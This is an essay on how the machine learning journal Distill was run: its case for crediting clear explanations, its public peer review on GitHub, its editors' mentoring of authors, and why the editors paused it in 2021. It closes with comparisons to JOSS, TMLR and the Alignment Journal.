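# How Distill worked as a journal: its editors, public peer review and mentoring of authors

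## What Distill was and what made it a journal

Distill was an online-only, peer-reviewed journal of machine learning. Its first articles date from September 2016, it launched formally on 20 March 2017, and it has taken no new submissions since 2 July 2021. Its founders and first editors, Shan Carter and Chris Olah, both worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group. They and the editors who joined later did the work unpaid, on top of their research jobs.

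Distill articles were web pages rather than PDFs, and many had interactive diagrams. In an early article on attention, a technique that lets a neural network focus on part of its input or memory, readers could move the mouse over a diagram and see the focus shift from one stored value to another. The editors published new research, but they also wanted tutorials, reviews and other explanations of results that specialists already knew. The founders believed that these explanations deserved the same standing as research, and that a journal could give it to them.

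### Research debt and the theory of academic credit

Olah and Carter (2017) made the argument for this in *Research Debt*, an essay the journal published two days after its launch. They compared learning a field to climbing a mountain on which every generation piles more stones. They thought much of the climb, which researchers tend to regard as a rite of passage, was avoidable. In their view, it was so long because people publish results and move on without digesting them or explaining them well. They called this accumulated unfinished work research debt, after the "technical debt" that programmers take on when they write code quickly and leave others to struggle with it.

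They also gave the idea a rough mathematical form. If N researchers all want to follow one another's work, each has to explain their own ideas once, which takes effort a regardless of the size of the group, and understand the ideas of the other N − 1, which takes effort b for each. The burden per person is about a + bN. Across the whole group, the effort of explaining grows in proportion to N and the effort of understanding in proportion to N². Explaining more carefully raises a and lowers b, which in a large field saves much more effort than it takes. Without that care, people can no longer keep up, so they retreat into narrower specialities and the field fragments.

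Olah and Carter thought few researchers made this trade, despite its value, mainly because there was no career path in it. In their view, plenty of people wanted to do this work, but other researchers did not see it as a real contribution. Based on their own experience rather than a survey, they rejected the idea that the main cause was researchers wanting their work to look difficult or disliking explaining.

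A journal seemed like a way to solve these problems. Several of Distill's backers announced it in posts on 20 March 2017. On Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) argued that existing journals and conferences served such work poorly because none specialised in it and their format could not carry interactive graphics. Authors with nowhere to publish got no academic credit. Some got round this by wrapping a conventional paper around a piece of unconventional work so that it would count. These "proxy papers", as the editors called them on the journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, took extra work and split readers' attention.

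The founders planned a journal, a prize and a set of tools for making interactive articles. The prize was legally separate from the journal and open to work from any venue. Distill advertised awards of $10,000 each, from an initial endowment of $125,000.

Olah had a personal stake in the theory. On the day Distill launched, Olah (2017) announced on his own blog that he would stop writing his deep learning articles there. People had read those articles more than two million times, and some university courses used them. But his talent was for explaining other people's discoveries, and he found it hard not to regard that as secondary to research. "Often, my work felt illegitimate in some way," he wrote. A journal would make such work legitimate, for him and for others who had told him they had the same worry.

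He gave two further reasons. On a personal blog, most of the credit goes to the owner, and a company's blog shuts out collaborators from elsewhere, whereas Distill would list all authors and their affiliations at the top, as a paper does. He also wanted to keep his technical writing off his personal site, so that he could use the site to write about other things, such as animal welfare, without exploiting the attention of machine learning researchers. Of the three reasons, only legitimacy required a journal, since a neutral website would have been enough for the other two.

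### The apparatus of a journal

For its authors to get academic credit, Distill had to fit into the systems academics use to find, cite and count publications. It had an ISSN, 2476-0757, the standard number that identifies a periodical, and was registered with the Library of Congress. Each article had a DOI, a permanent identifier, which Distill registered through CrossRef, the agency that most scholarly publishers use. Olah and Carter's essay, for example, is 10.23915/distill.00005. Articles also appeared in Google Scholar. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, announcing the journal on the blog of the start-up investor Y Combinator, expected this to help authors receive credit. Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, presented these arrangements as the journal's link to traditional scholarly publishing. All articles carried a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt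 a work if they credit its authors.

Kent Anderson, a former publishing executive at several medical journals, objected in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018) that Distill was citing its ISSN as though it conferred authority, when thousands of journals and magazines obtain one as a clerical step. He was right about the ISSN. Both it and a DOI are identifiers, not evidence of quality. They made Distill's articles easy to cite and find, which mattered for the founders' purpose, but any claim to quality had to rest on the peer review, which Distill ran on the software site GitHub. Anderson found that method intriguing, but he had more serious doubts about the journal's independence from Google.

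Distill published each article as soon as review was complete. To suit library systems, the editors grouped articles into monthly issues and yearly volumes, according to Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians*. Issue numbers match the calendar month, so the first issue, from September 2016, is Vol 1, Issue 9. The numbering skips months without articles. Anderson found it odd that the first paper was six months older than the launch. The editors explained that they had run Distill informally for a while before declaring it a journal.

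The archive page lists 33 monthly issues over 61 months, so Distill published something in a little over half of those months. The last issue, Vol 6, Issue 9, is for September 2021. It came two months after submissions closed because the editors let papers already under review continue. Two articles on graph neural networks appear above the hiatus notice on the contents page. Anderson wrote in June 2018 that the journal was not gaining momentum, and he was right about that year, which had only three monthly issues. There were six in 2019 and ten in 2020, though a single thread (a growing collection of short articles on one topic) could account for several of them.

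The arrangements for preservation were less developed. The editors published in standard web formats, kept copies in several parts of the world and had the Internet Archive hold an independent copy. They intended to look into LOCKSS, a system in which many libraries each keep their own copy of a journal, but the archive page still lists this as a plan. The licence allowed any library to store the articles without asking. When an article was published, Distill also took over its GitHub repository, which held every version of its files.

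Distill's most burdensome rule for authors was its ban on publishing the same thing twice. In the instructions for authors, *Publishing in the Distill Research Journal*, the editors refused anything identical or substantially similar to content that had appeared elsewhere. An article had to differ substantially from any formal publication, and the editors were wary of work already released informally. This restricted machine learning researchers, who routinely post their papers on the preprint server arXiv. The editors believed Distill could make unusual work legitimate only if people saw it as a primary academic publication. They particularly wanted to avoid the impression that a Distill article was the "accompanying blog post" for a paper on arXiv. If people had seen articles that way, the arXiv paper would have kept the credit, and Distill would have been reproducing the proxy papers that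 its founders complained about.

### Editors and steering committee

Each Distill editor was responsible for publication decisions within a particular range of subjects. For the first year or so, the only editors were Carter, a software engineer, and Olah, a research scientist. Olah later led research at OpenAI on how neural networks work internally, and then co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The third editor was Arvind Satyanarayan, who came from data visualisation and the study of how people interact with computers. Distill's editors announced his arrival in *Distill Update 2018* in August 2018, although Anderson had written in June that he had been an editor since May.

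Ludwig Schubert's role is less clear. He co-authored six entries on Distill's contents page, including *Feature Visualization* and *Activation Atlas*. On the discussion site Hacker News, under the name ludwigschubert, he described his work as clear explanations of machine learning at Distill, but gave no title or dates. This evidence connects him with the journal but doesn't establish that he was an editor.

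By July 2021 the team had grown. The hiatus notice was published under the editorial team's name and drafted by Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. It doesn't give the dates they joined, but Greydanus probably joined between January 2020 and July 2021. In January 2020 Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, was still writing as an author, grateful for the chance to work with Olah and others from the editorial team. This would fit the editors' habit, which they acknowledged in 2021, of inviting Distill authors to become editors. Cammarata was also a Distill author, on the thread about the inner circuits of a neural network.

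In 2018, Distill's editors planned to expand slowly into other disciplines. They wanted two editors for each new topic so that nobody would have to judge difficult cases alone. But the journal's articles stayed in or near machine learning.

A steering committee of senior researchers and designers oversaw the editors, at least formally. Nielsen was a member. In *Distill*, a post on OpenAI's blog, Brockman and Karpathy (2017) announced that Andrej Karpathy would serve on it. Mohamed and King (2017) announced in a DeepMind piece, also titled *Distill*, that Shakir Mohamed would serve too. Packt's *Google Distill* also lists two members from outside machine learning: Mike Bostock, who created the visualisation software D3.js, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the New York Times.

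Carter and Olah wrote that the committee led Distill, while Nielsen wrote that it supported the two editors, which seems closer to what it did in practice. When the editors had a conflict of interest over a submission, they went through committee members to find an independent editor, and in 2018 they thanked the researcher Ian Goodfellow for his patience with these requests. By then they needed independent editors so often that they wanted a way to find them without troubling the committee. Anyone with a concern about misconduct could also approach individual committee members.

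### Readers, citations and the verdict of 2021

In their August 2018 update, Distill's editors reported 12 papers, more than a million unique readers and over 2.9 million page views. Some articles came with programming notebooks, which more than 6,000 readers had opened, about 3% of those who viewed these articles. Papers averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar, which the editors calculated would place Distill in the top 2% of journals in Journal Citation Reports, a standard index.

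They themselves called the comparison somewhat unfair, because it is easier to publish mostly influential papers when you publish very few. Also, with 12 papers, one or two widely cited ones can raise the average a lot, and Google Scholar generally finds more citations than the database behind Journal Citation Reports. The figures do show that researchers read and cited Distill, but they don't show whether an article there helped anyone get a job or a promotion, which is what the founders' theory was about.

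Three years later, Distill's editorial team (2021) wrote in *Distill Hiatus* that they no longer believed the journal worked as an "adapter" between online work and the traditional system of academic rewards, as they had intended. They still thought Distill had done a lot of good, but not because it was a journal.

One reason was that the editors now thought more liberal institutions take a high-quality article seriously wherever it appears, while more conservative ones remain unmoved even when it appears in a journal. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Olah said that only a small group of institutions were close enough to the middle for the journal to make a difference. The editors offered no record of hiring or promotion decisions to support this impression. Most of Distill's early authors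 also worked for Google rather than universities, so the theory may never have been tested very thoroughly.

The other reason was that credit had not been the main obstacle. The larger obstacles were the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skill that the work demands. There were signs of this from the start. Olah reported in 2017 that most of his blog articles had taken him between 50 and 200 hours, and the journal's own instructions warned authors to expect more than 100. Olah said in the interview that even if a university treats a tutorial exactly like a paper, few people will write one for their careers when it takes five times as much work.

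## How a submission was reviewed, and for what

Authors submitted an article as a set of web files in a GitHub repository. They gave Distill's reviewing account access to the repository and then emailed the editors. Distill considered only complete articles and judged them as submitted. Before publication, its software automatically built the latest draft and put it at a password-protected address, which authors could share with colleagues for early comments.

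### From submission to publication

An editor first decided whether the submission looked like a fit for the journal. This took about one to four weeks and was meant to save everyone effort on poor fits. For a submission that passed, the editor chose outside reviewers based on the expertise the article needed. Peer review then took roughly one to three months. Reviewers wrote their comments in issues, the discussion pages attached to the repository, where authors could answer them.

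The editors warned that these estimated times varied a lot with how quickly authors responded. Greydanus advised future authors to expect review to take about twice as long as at a conference. In 2018 the editors admitted that the process had been "slow and indecisive" for some authors, and by 2021 they thought it had become much slower than they had intended.

Review continued after publication. Readers could open new issues, which Distill's moderators oversaw, and if an author left a significant problem unaddressed, Distill could display it in the article's margin. This gave authors a strong reason to respond. A critical letter to a conventional journal usually appears separately from the paper, and many of the paper's readers never see it. Readers could also submit corrections as pull requests, proposed edits that a repository's owner can accept or decline. The editors reserved the right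 to publish editorials, commentary and invited pieces without peer review, as long as they marked them clearly.

The editors' favourite example was Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017), which explains momentum, a way of speeding up the standard method for training neural networks by letting each step carry over some of the previous one. Carter and Olah helped extensively with the draft, and the article came out in April 2017, more than a year before the editors revised their review policy. Two outsiders reviewed it, Matt Hoffman under his own name and Reviewer B anonymously. The article links to both reviews, and to a discussion with another GitHub user, at the bottom of the page.

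Goh, a specialist, thanked Reviewer B for finding "two non-trivial errors in the original manuscript". After publication, a reader named Osemwaro Pedro found a smaller, off-by-one error in an equation, which the author, two editors and two reviewers had apparently missed. Another reader, Dan Schmidt, corrected typing and grammatical mistakes throughout the text. This is a single case, and the editors chose it to show their system at its best, but it suggests that reviewers before publication and readers after it caught different things.

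### What outsiders could see

Distill's editors said in their 2018 update that this openness had worked well. Readers of the momentum article could see its early development, the exchanges with reviewers and every change since publication. Some other journals publish reviewers' reports, but readers usually get only the reports and the finished paper. With a Distill repository, they could also check whether the author had fixed what a reviewer complained about.

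But Distill guaranteed that an article's repository and reviews would become public only if it published the article. Authors could keep the repository private during review, and if the article wasn't published, the reviews stayed private unless the author chose to share them. The editors wrote that their standards forced them to reject many articles, including good ones that other venues might have accepted. Outsiders can't study those rejections, so they can't calculate an acceptance rate or check whether the editors held everyone to the same standard. The public reviews probably also make Distill's reviewers look kinder than they were, because the reviews that led to rejections are mostly missing.

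Reviewers could sign their reviews or remain anonymous, as the two reviewers of Goh's article did. Authors would have found it hard to hide their identity from reviewers, because they submitted from GitHub accounts, in repositories that record who made each change. Many machine learning venues hide authors' identities to stop reviewers favouring well-known names.

GitHub is also limited as an archive because it stores issues on its own servers, separately from the files in a repository. A library that makes an ordinary copy of a Distill repository gets the article and its full history, but not the reviews.

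### The reviewer worksheet

Distill asked outside reviewers to score each article on a worksheet, and encouraged authors to try it on their own drafts first. The editors wrote it with comments from the community, including Goh, and froze it at version 0.3. It has eleven items, each scored from 1 to 5, under three headings.

| Heading | Items scored from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Advancing the dialogue | Significance of the contributions |
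| Outstanding communication | Structure and focus; writing style; style of diagrams and interfaces; impact of diagrams, interfaces and "tools for thought"; readability, given the difficulty of the topic |
| Scientific correctness and integrity | Support for the claims; critical evaluation of limitations; ease of replicating or falsifying the results; citation of relevant work; overall intellectual honesty |

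Reviewers had to say what kind of contribution an article made before scoring its significance. This could be a better explanation of a known result, a conceptual advance, a new tool or social impact. They also had to consider the article's length, so a short article with a narrow but valuable point could score well.

The items on communication covered much more than prose. Diagrams got one score for style and another for impact. Under impact, reviewers considered whether the article gave readers a new way to picture the subject, a better notation or a helpful analogy, so an ordinary-looking diagram could score well on impact if it changed how people thought. The editors believed that the best explanations helped develop the ideas they presented, and again gave Goh's article as their example. While turning a mental model into an interactive diagram, Goh had found places where the model was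 incomplete.

Under integrity, reviewers considered whether the evidence supported the claims and how easily a lay person would understand the article's limitations. Conjecture was welcome if the author presented it as conjecture. In their instructions to authors, the editors added that the high-level description of the work had to match the results. Much of this is about clarity too. An author who buried a weakness in technical language, or described an experiment too vaguely for anyone to repeat, would lose marks for integrity even if every result was correct. The editors probably judged clarity as well as correctness because they thought an article could mislead people without containing a false statement.

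The worksheet has no weighting, total or pass mark. The scores were there to inform an editor's judgement. Adding them up would have made communication and integrity worth 25 points each out of 55, and significance only 5, but the editors surely didn't consider significance minor. They wrote on the form that even the best communicated content "is only as valuable as the underlying content", and their instructions required every article to advance the field's discussions significantly. An author with middling marks for writing and high marks for everything else couldn't tell from the form whether the article would be accepted. Reviewers also had no written standard for the style of diagrams, since the frozen version still refers to a "forthcoming" style guide.

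### Reviewing a paper from elsewhere

In 2019 the editors organised a public review of a paper that Distill hadn't published, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which had come out in May. Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a neural network misclassify them. Researchers had tended to regard them as a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the alterations exploit patterns that networks rely on, which people can't see but which do help to tell one kind of image from another.

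*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* caused a great deal of debate, and Distill's editors invited researchers to comment on it. Ferenc Huszár's blog discussions of papers gave them the idea, but they thought an organised forum would encourage more people to put effort into other people's work. Some of the commenters were already investigating the results, and the editors approached others for their expertise. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments and the replies from the paper's authors. Each comment had its own DOI, as did the set of replies, so researchers could cite them separately.

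Some commenters spent weeks on the work. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, a researcher at Harvard and OpenAI, each rebuilt one of the paper's main experiments independently. Both had been sceptical but found that it worked.

In that experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten classes, altered each one so that a trained network mistook it for a particular wrong class, and labelled it as that class. To a person, the collection looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, when guessing would give about 10%, so the alterations must have carried information about the classes.

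In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) then looked for alterations that carried no useful features. He searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still recognised the true class. In one version of the test, these alterations fooled their target 99.3% of the time and a freshly trained network 1.7% of the time. Alterations made in the standard way fooled the freshly trained network 82.5% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his alterations, the resulting network classified 2.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 33.2% for the standard method. He concluded that adversarial examples can be either features or bugs, depending on how one looks for them.

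Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to deny this. They listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among their "non-claims", thanked Nakkiran for pointing out how natural the misunderstanding was, and promised to make the paper clearer.

They did so within a week. In a footnote to the revised version of 12 August, they acknowledged that adversarial examples can have other causes and gave Nakkiran's as the example. They also used his result as evidence for their own explanation of why an alteration made for one network often fools others. His alterations did not fool other networks, and a new network could not learn from them.

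Goh's comments led to changes too. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that in a variant of the experiment with randomly chosen labels, some of the network's success came from faint traces of ordinary, robust patterns, which alone were enough for 23.5% accuracy. Goh found no such leak in the variant with fixed wrong labels, which was the stronger evidence for the original paper's thesis. The authors cited the finding in another footnote. In response to a separate comment, they conceded that their formal definition didn't fully capture the intuitive idea of a non-robust feature.

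But they kept the title, the main thesis and the definition that Nakkiran had called "vacuous". The discussion made the paper's claims more precise and gave readers independent evidence that the experiments worked. Conventional reviewers might have asked for similar clarifications, but they seldom rerun experiments.

### The Circuits thread

In 2018 the editors worried that their high standards might discourage authors from sharing early results, and threads were partly a response to this. In *Thread: Circuits* (2020), Distill invited short articles on individual neurons, and the connections between them, in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons. Each article could cover a topic too small for a normal paper, and experts in neighbouring fields would add critical comments. The editors told readers to treat all of it as early, exploratory research.

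Anyone could propose an article for a thread in an open channel on Slack, a group messaging service. Researchers who had already published in the thread decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor settled any disagreement. This was quicker than full peer review, and the people deciding knew the subject well, but they also already believed in the research programme. A sceptic could publish a critical comment but, unless there was a dispute, had no say in what was included. That seems acceptable for work labelled as exploratory, as long as readers don't give it the same weight as an article reviewed by outsiders. The editors thought the format might turn out to be great or terrible, and planned to try two threads before deciding.

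### The editors' doubts about journal review

By the time Distill's editors announced the hiatus in 2021, they doubted that ordinary journal review was worthwhile. They accepted that it can catch errors, filter out weak papers, give feedback to junior researchers who can't get it elsewhere, and make rival groups engage with each other's criticism. But they weren't sure it was the best way to do any of these things. They argued that for every paper where errors could harm the public, such as one about COVID, there are thousands read only by the same few researchers whom journals ask to review them.

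The editors preferred to concentrate review on important and controversial papers. From their experience with discussion articles, they believed reviewers would put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when the paper mattered to the community and others would see the review as a scientific contribution. The 2019 discussion fits this, but we can't tell from it whether the paper's importance or the credit for reviewing made the difference. The paper was already famous, the comments were citable, and some of the commenters were working on it before Distill approached them. Nobody recorded how many hours they spent or tried offering the same credit for reviewing an obscure paper.

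Reviewing only the papers that matter is also hard in practice, because someone has to pick them out first. Attention on social media worked well enough for Ilyas and colleagues, but it tends to favour authors and institutions that people already know. Goh's tutorial on momentum wasn't controversial, yet an ordinary anonymous reviewer found two substantial errors in it.

The editors argued more persuasively that authors have the most at stake in formal review and the least control over it, while editors and reviewers have little reason to hurry. When authors ask colleagues for comments before submitting, they can organise it quickly, and the colleagues concentrate on helping rather than on deciding whether to accept the paper. This works well for researchers with knowledgeable and generous colleagues, but it does much less for the junior researchers the editors also wanted to help. The editors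 didn't explain how self-publication would reach them.

### Two journals that still do parts of this

The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS), which publishes short papers about research software, also reviews submissions in GitHub issues and is still running. JOSS reviews are public from the start, so outsiders can follow submissions that fail as well as those that succeed. At Distill, outsiders could read the reviews of an unpublished article only if its author chose to share them. JOSS reviewers work through a checklist with many items they can test directly, such as whether the software installs and has documentation and a licence, while Distill's reviewers had to judge whether a diagram offered a new way of thinking. The survival of JOSS suggests that reviewing on GitHub was not what made Distill hard to sustain.

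Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) has taken up the other part of Distill's approach, judging how well authors explain their work, but it otherwise works quite differently. Its reviewers don't know who the authors are, and its editors value technical correctness over subjective judgements of significance, whereas Distill's reviewers had to score significance.

On 28 August 2026 TMLR's editors-in-chief announced a greater emphasis on clear writing. Until then, according to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, reviewers considered whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supported the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* now also require a paper to communicate its findings clearly to its intended audience, which the editors specify means human readers. They add that a paper written by current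 AI systems with little or no human involvement is unlikely to meet this standard.

Distill wanted outstanding communication, whereas TMLR's reviewers are to object to poor presentation only if it materially hinders understanding of the work or its relevance, so a plain, competent paper passes. This lower standard is easier to apply to TMLR's many submissions, because reviewers only have to notice where they got lost. Since July 2026, each submission has also received an experimental AI-generated review, which the editors restrict to soundness, leaving human reviewers to judge clarity.

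## The editors' work as mentors and why it could not last

Distill's editors set a high standard for communication and helped authors meet it. They worked with authors on diagrams, writing style and the best way to explain the science, sometimes spending more than a full working week on an early article. In 2021 they described this feedback and mentoring as the largest part of what the journal did, although readers never saw it.

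### Why the editors took it on

The founders knew from the start that most researchers couldn't produce the kind of article they wanted to publish. Few researchers learn to design diagrams, and fewer still can program interactive ones. Rejecting everyone without these skills would have left Distill with very little to publish, so the editors decided to help authors acquire them. They later called this "a pretty radical review process".

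Authors still did most of the work, and the editors told them to expect to spend 100 hours or more of their own time. In their instructions, the editors suggested that authors decide whether an article suited Distill by asking themselves if they were willing to put in however long it took. This usually meant that at least one author had to be very enthusiastic about explaining things.

Sam Greydanus, who later joined the editorial team, described what this was like. For his article on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, he re-read the standard textbook, watched a course of lectures and spent a lot of time at a whiteboard. He deleted the whole draft and started again a couple of times. He drew the diagrams in Illustrator and programmed the interactive demonstrations himself, while Olah and other editors spent a lot of time teaching him the skills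 and ways of thinking he needed. He found the process frustrating and sometimes painful, but thought it made him a better researcher and recommended it to others.

By this account, the editors were teaching Greydanus to write a Distill article rather than writing it for him. That takes longer than correcting a draft, but the author can use the skills again, and in this case the journal eventually gained an editor. Greydanus succeeded, though, and an author who was rejected after the same process might have described it differently.

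### How many hours it took

In August 2018 Distill's editors wrote that mentoring could take "as much as 20-80 hours per article". In 2021 they recalled that volunteers had often spent 50 hours or more on early articles, which they compared to writing a short article of their own. Both figures are the editors' estimates, and they didn't publish a record of their hours.

If the editors had spent 20 to 80 hours on each of the 12 papers they had published by August 2018, they would have worked between 240 and 960 unpaid hours. This is an illustration, not a measured total. It may be too high, because "as much as" suggests that some articles took less time, and because some of the papers were the editors' own. But it also leaves out any help they gave with submissions they later rejected, as well as the ordinary work of finding reviewers and making decisions.

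Distill's first articles had appeared about 100 weeks earlier, and for nearly all of that time there were only two editors. If the illustrative total is spread evenly over those weeks and split between two people, it comes to between one and five hours a week each. That is a serious commitment on top of a research job, but many people volunteer that much time without burning out. So the mentoring hours alone probably don't explain what happened. Drafts don't arrive evenly, and the editors were also running reviews, writing their own articles and judging a prize.

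The editors also fell behind on the 2018 Distill Prize. They had received 59 entries, and by August they had not awarded it. Several entries were lecture series with many hours of content, which they hadn't expected and had no good way to evaluate. They admitted that they had also been perfectionists about the judging, and hoped to finish by Thanksgiving. Judging a prize requires no mentoring, so this delay suggests that the editors had a general habit of promising careful individual attention without limiting how much people could ask for.

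### Why mentoring and editing didn't fit together

A good mentor gets involved early, when it is still easy to change direction. Distill's editors usually first saw a project as a draft, after the author had settled on the main idea and the structure. An editor who thought that these were the problem could either ask for a new article or help polish the existing one despite its flaws. In the hiatus notice, the editors wrote that their advice often came too late for this reason.

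The editors also had little control over whom they mentored. They thought mentors should work with people who share their interests, and take on only as many as they can help properly. Doctoral supervisors can do this because they choose their students, but a journal has to deal with everyone who submits. The editors found it overwhelming to offer mentoring to all of them. Many of these authors hadn't realised how much effort a Distill article would take, so an editor could put in a lot of time before finding out that the author wasn't willing to do the same.

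The most difficult problem was that the same editor had to support an author and then accept or reject the article. An editor might spend 40 hours on a draft, and the author might follow the editor's advice for months, only for the article to be improved but still not good enough. Rejecting it would seem like a betrayal and waste the editor's work, but accepting it would lower the journal's standards. Asking for another round of changes would postpone the choice. In 2018 Distill's editors called these dual roles "paralyzing" and partly blamed them for the slow reviews some authors had experienced. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the author offered to make them a co-author, which made it even harder for the editor to judge the article independently.

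Universities have a similar problem with doctoral theses, and many have someone other than the supervisor examine the student. Distill could have split the roles too, with one editor mentoring and another deciding. But with two editors who worked closely together, the second would hardly have been an outsider, and Distill already had trouble finding independent people to handle its conflicts of interest.

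### The reform of August 2018

In response, the editors removed the mentoring policy from the journal's rules in August 2018 and began to consider only complete articles, which they judged as submitted. Reviewers would still give detailed feedback, but authors could no longer expect an editor to work with them on a rough draft until it was ready. The editors planned to look for ways to help many authors at once and to recruit more editors.

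This was a reasonable response to the problem of the dual roles, because an editor who hasn't promised to get an article into shape can reject it with less guilt. But the strain continued. In 2021, Distill's editors reported that although they had reduced their help over the years, each article still took significant work.

In January 2020, well over a year after the reform, Greydanus wrote about the editors' teaching, which suggests that they were still mentoring some people. Part of the reason may be that the new rules didn't apply by default to articles that had already been submitted, and his may have been one of them.

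A more important reason is that the editors had changed their promise, but the mentoring was still necessary because they still wanted outstanding communication and most researchers still couldn't design. When good research arrived in a poor article, an editor could reject it or help anyway, and the editors had volunteered because they loved explanations. They later admitted they had struggled to set clear limits on what they owed to authors.

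The requirement for complete articles saved the editors from working on drafts that might never be finished, but it also made one of the old problems worse, because any advice they gave now came even later in the project.

Authors also lost out, because the editors were less involved in improving each article than they had originally meant to be. By 2021 the editors thought their process had become like an ordinary journal's, and they were no longer sure it was worth the authors' time. They were still exhausted, even though they had given up much of what made Distill distinctive.

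### The decision to stop

On 2 July 2021, after struggling with the decision for several years, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus, which they said they might extend indefinitely. They would still allow additions to published threads and might publish commentary in a few cases. They encouraged other authors to publish articles on their own websites using Distill's free template, or to submit them to venues such as VISxAI, a workshop on explaining AI through visualisation. The journal's instructions to authors now describe the hiatus as indefinite.

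Several volunteers had burned out, and the editors took this as a sign that how they had set up the journal was partly to blame. They gave two explanations. First, their goals conflicted, because they wanted to mentor people they might have to reject, and to write beautiful articles themselves while running an independent venue. Second, their goals were unachievable. They had committed to bringing other people's articles up to an extremely high standard in their spare time, and were left with "a constant sense that we were falling short".

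This account is believable, mainly because the editors made the same complaints in 2018, when they still expected the journal to grow and had no closure to justify. It would also explain why a load that looks manageable as a weekly average could exhaust them. But the editors were diagnosing their own burnout, and they had no similar journal with a different structure to compare Distill with. They also didn't discuss whether changes in their careers played a part. Olah, for example, changed employers twice while Distill was running.

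The editors considered handing Distill to someone else but decided against it. They thought much of its value came from illustrating "a weird and idiosyncratic vision", and they wanted to preserve it as it was rather than see it continue with weaker editing. They also worried that keeping a half-hearted Distill going might deter people from starting something better and lead admirers to attempt a level of editing that its own volunteers couldn't keep up.

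These are good arguments against continuing the journal badly, but weaker arguments against a successor. The editors were entitled to protect a body of work they were proud of, but doing so meant that anyone who wanted to continue it had to start a new journal. Although a new journal could use Distill's template, it would have to build its own reputation and readership, which had taken Distill five years.

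### Would paid editors have saved it?

A rival view is that the model's only flaw was that volunteers ran it in their spare time. If good articles need 50 hours of help from a skilled person, a journal should employ skilled people. On this view, Distill needed at least two full-time editors who shared the same taste. Recruiting more part-time volunteers wouldn't have been enough, because training them to the founders' standard would have been close to a full-time job, and at first would have taken the founders longer than doing the editing themselves.

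Two full-time editors work roughly 3,400 hours a year between them. If they spent half of that on mentoring, at 50 hours an article, they could help with 34 articles a year, nearly three times as many as Distill published in its first two years. If mentoring had been their paid job rather than a favour, they could also have contacted promising authors early, and one editor could have mentored an author while the other decided whether to accept the article.

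However, these editors would have been hard to find. They needed to understand current machine learning research and be excellent at both writing and design, and most people like that would rather do research. There is no sign that either founder wanted to leave research to edit full-time. Paying editors also wouldn't have reduced the 100 hours or more that authors spent on each article. And by 2021 the editors no longer believed that Distill was useful because it was a journal, so they had little reason to raise money for one. In the hiatus notice they discussed handing the journal over, but not hiring staff.

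In *Distilling Research at Scale*, an essay for the Topos Institute, Oderinwale (2025) put more emphasis on the skills the work required. In her view, each Distill article needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist, and the team never made its methods easy enough for others to copy. She proposed libraries of reusable diagrams, contributions from a wider community, as on Wikipedia, and institutional support through grants and academic credit.

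Greydanus learned to make his own diagrams and demonstrations, so not every article needed a team of specialists. But the editors had to teach him, so Oderinwale is right that the skills were scarce. Reusable diagrams would help most with standard methods that many papers use, such as t-SNE, a way of drawing complicated data in two dimensions. They would help less with a new idea, because the author has to work out what the diagram should show.

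The editors' diagnosis is compatible with the case for paid staff. Pay would have given the editors enough time, and a second editor could have taken over as judge. But a paid Distill would still have depended on a few unusual people, and the founders' account suggests that they found it hard to do less than their best for an author, whether or not they had the time.

### Later attempts to pay for the work or reduce it

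Nobody seems to have tried a version of Distill with full-time mentors. The closest recent experiment with pay is the Alignment Journal, which publishes research on understanding and steering AI systems and pays its reviewers. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that it was open to all submissions. The journal also credits reviewers by name, publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper and uses language models to help with the editorial work.

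In plans they published before the launch, the Alignment Journal's organisers expected to pay about $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline. The organisers thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable. They had already tried paying reviewers for the proceedings of a 2025 conference. The first reports arrived promptly, but the reviewers' later replies were slow, and the organisers couldn't tell how much of the promptness was due to the money and how much to the conference deadline.

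The Alignment Journal also divides up work that Distill's editors did themselves. Two managing editors run operations and strategy, and a board of senior editors makes the scholarly decisions. The journal also has a head of operations and a software lead, and charitable funders are paying for its first year. This should spare the editors much of the administration and make it easier to get reviews on time.

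But the journal is paying for reviewing, which was not what exhausted Distill's editors. The journal's main criteria for acceptance are correctness, insight and value to other researchers, and it has no plans to teach authors to write or design. Mentoring would also cost much more. A mentor who received the whole $3,000 for 50 hours of work would earn $60 an hour, which is not much for a senior machine learning researcher.

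One feature does address poor explanations, with less work than coaching authors would take. For each accepted paper, a reviewer writes one to three paragraphs telling potential readers what the paper contributes, where it is weak and who should read it. The organisers suggested a $300 bonus for this. The paper itself may be no clearer, but readers get an explanation from someone who has studied it closely.

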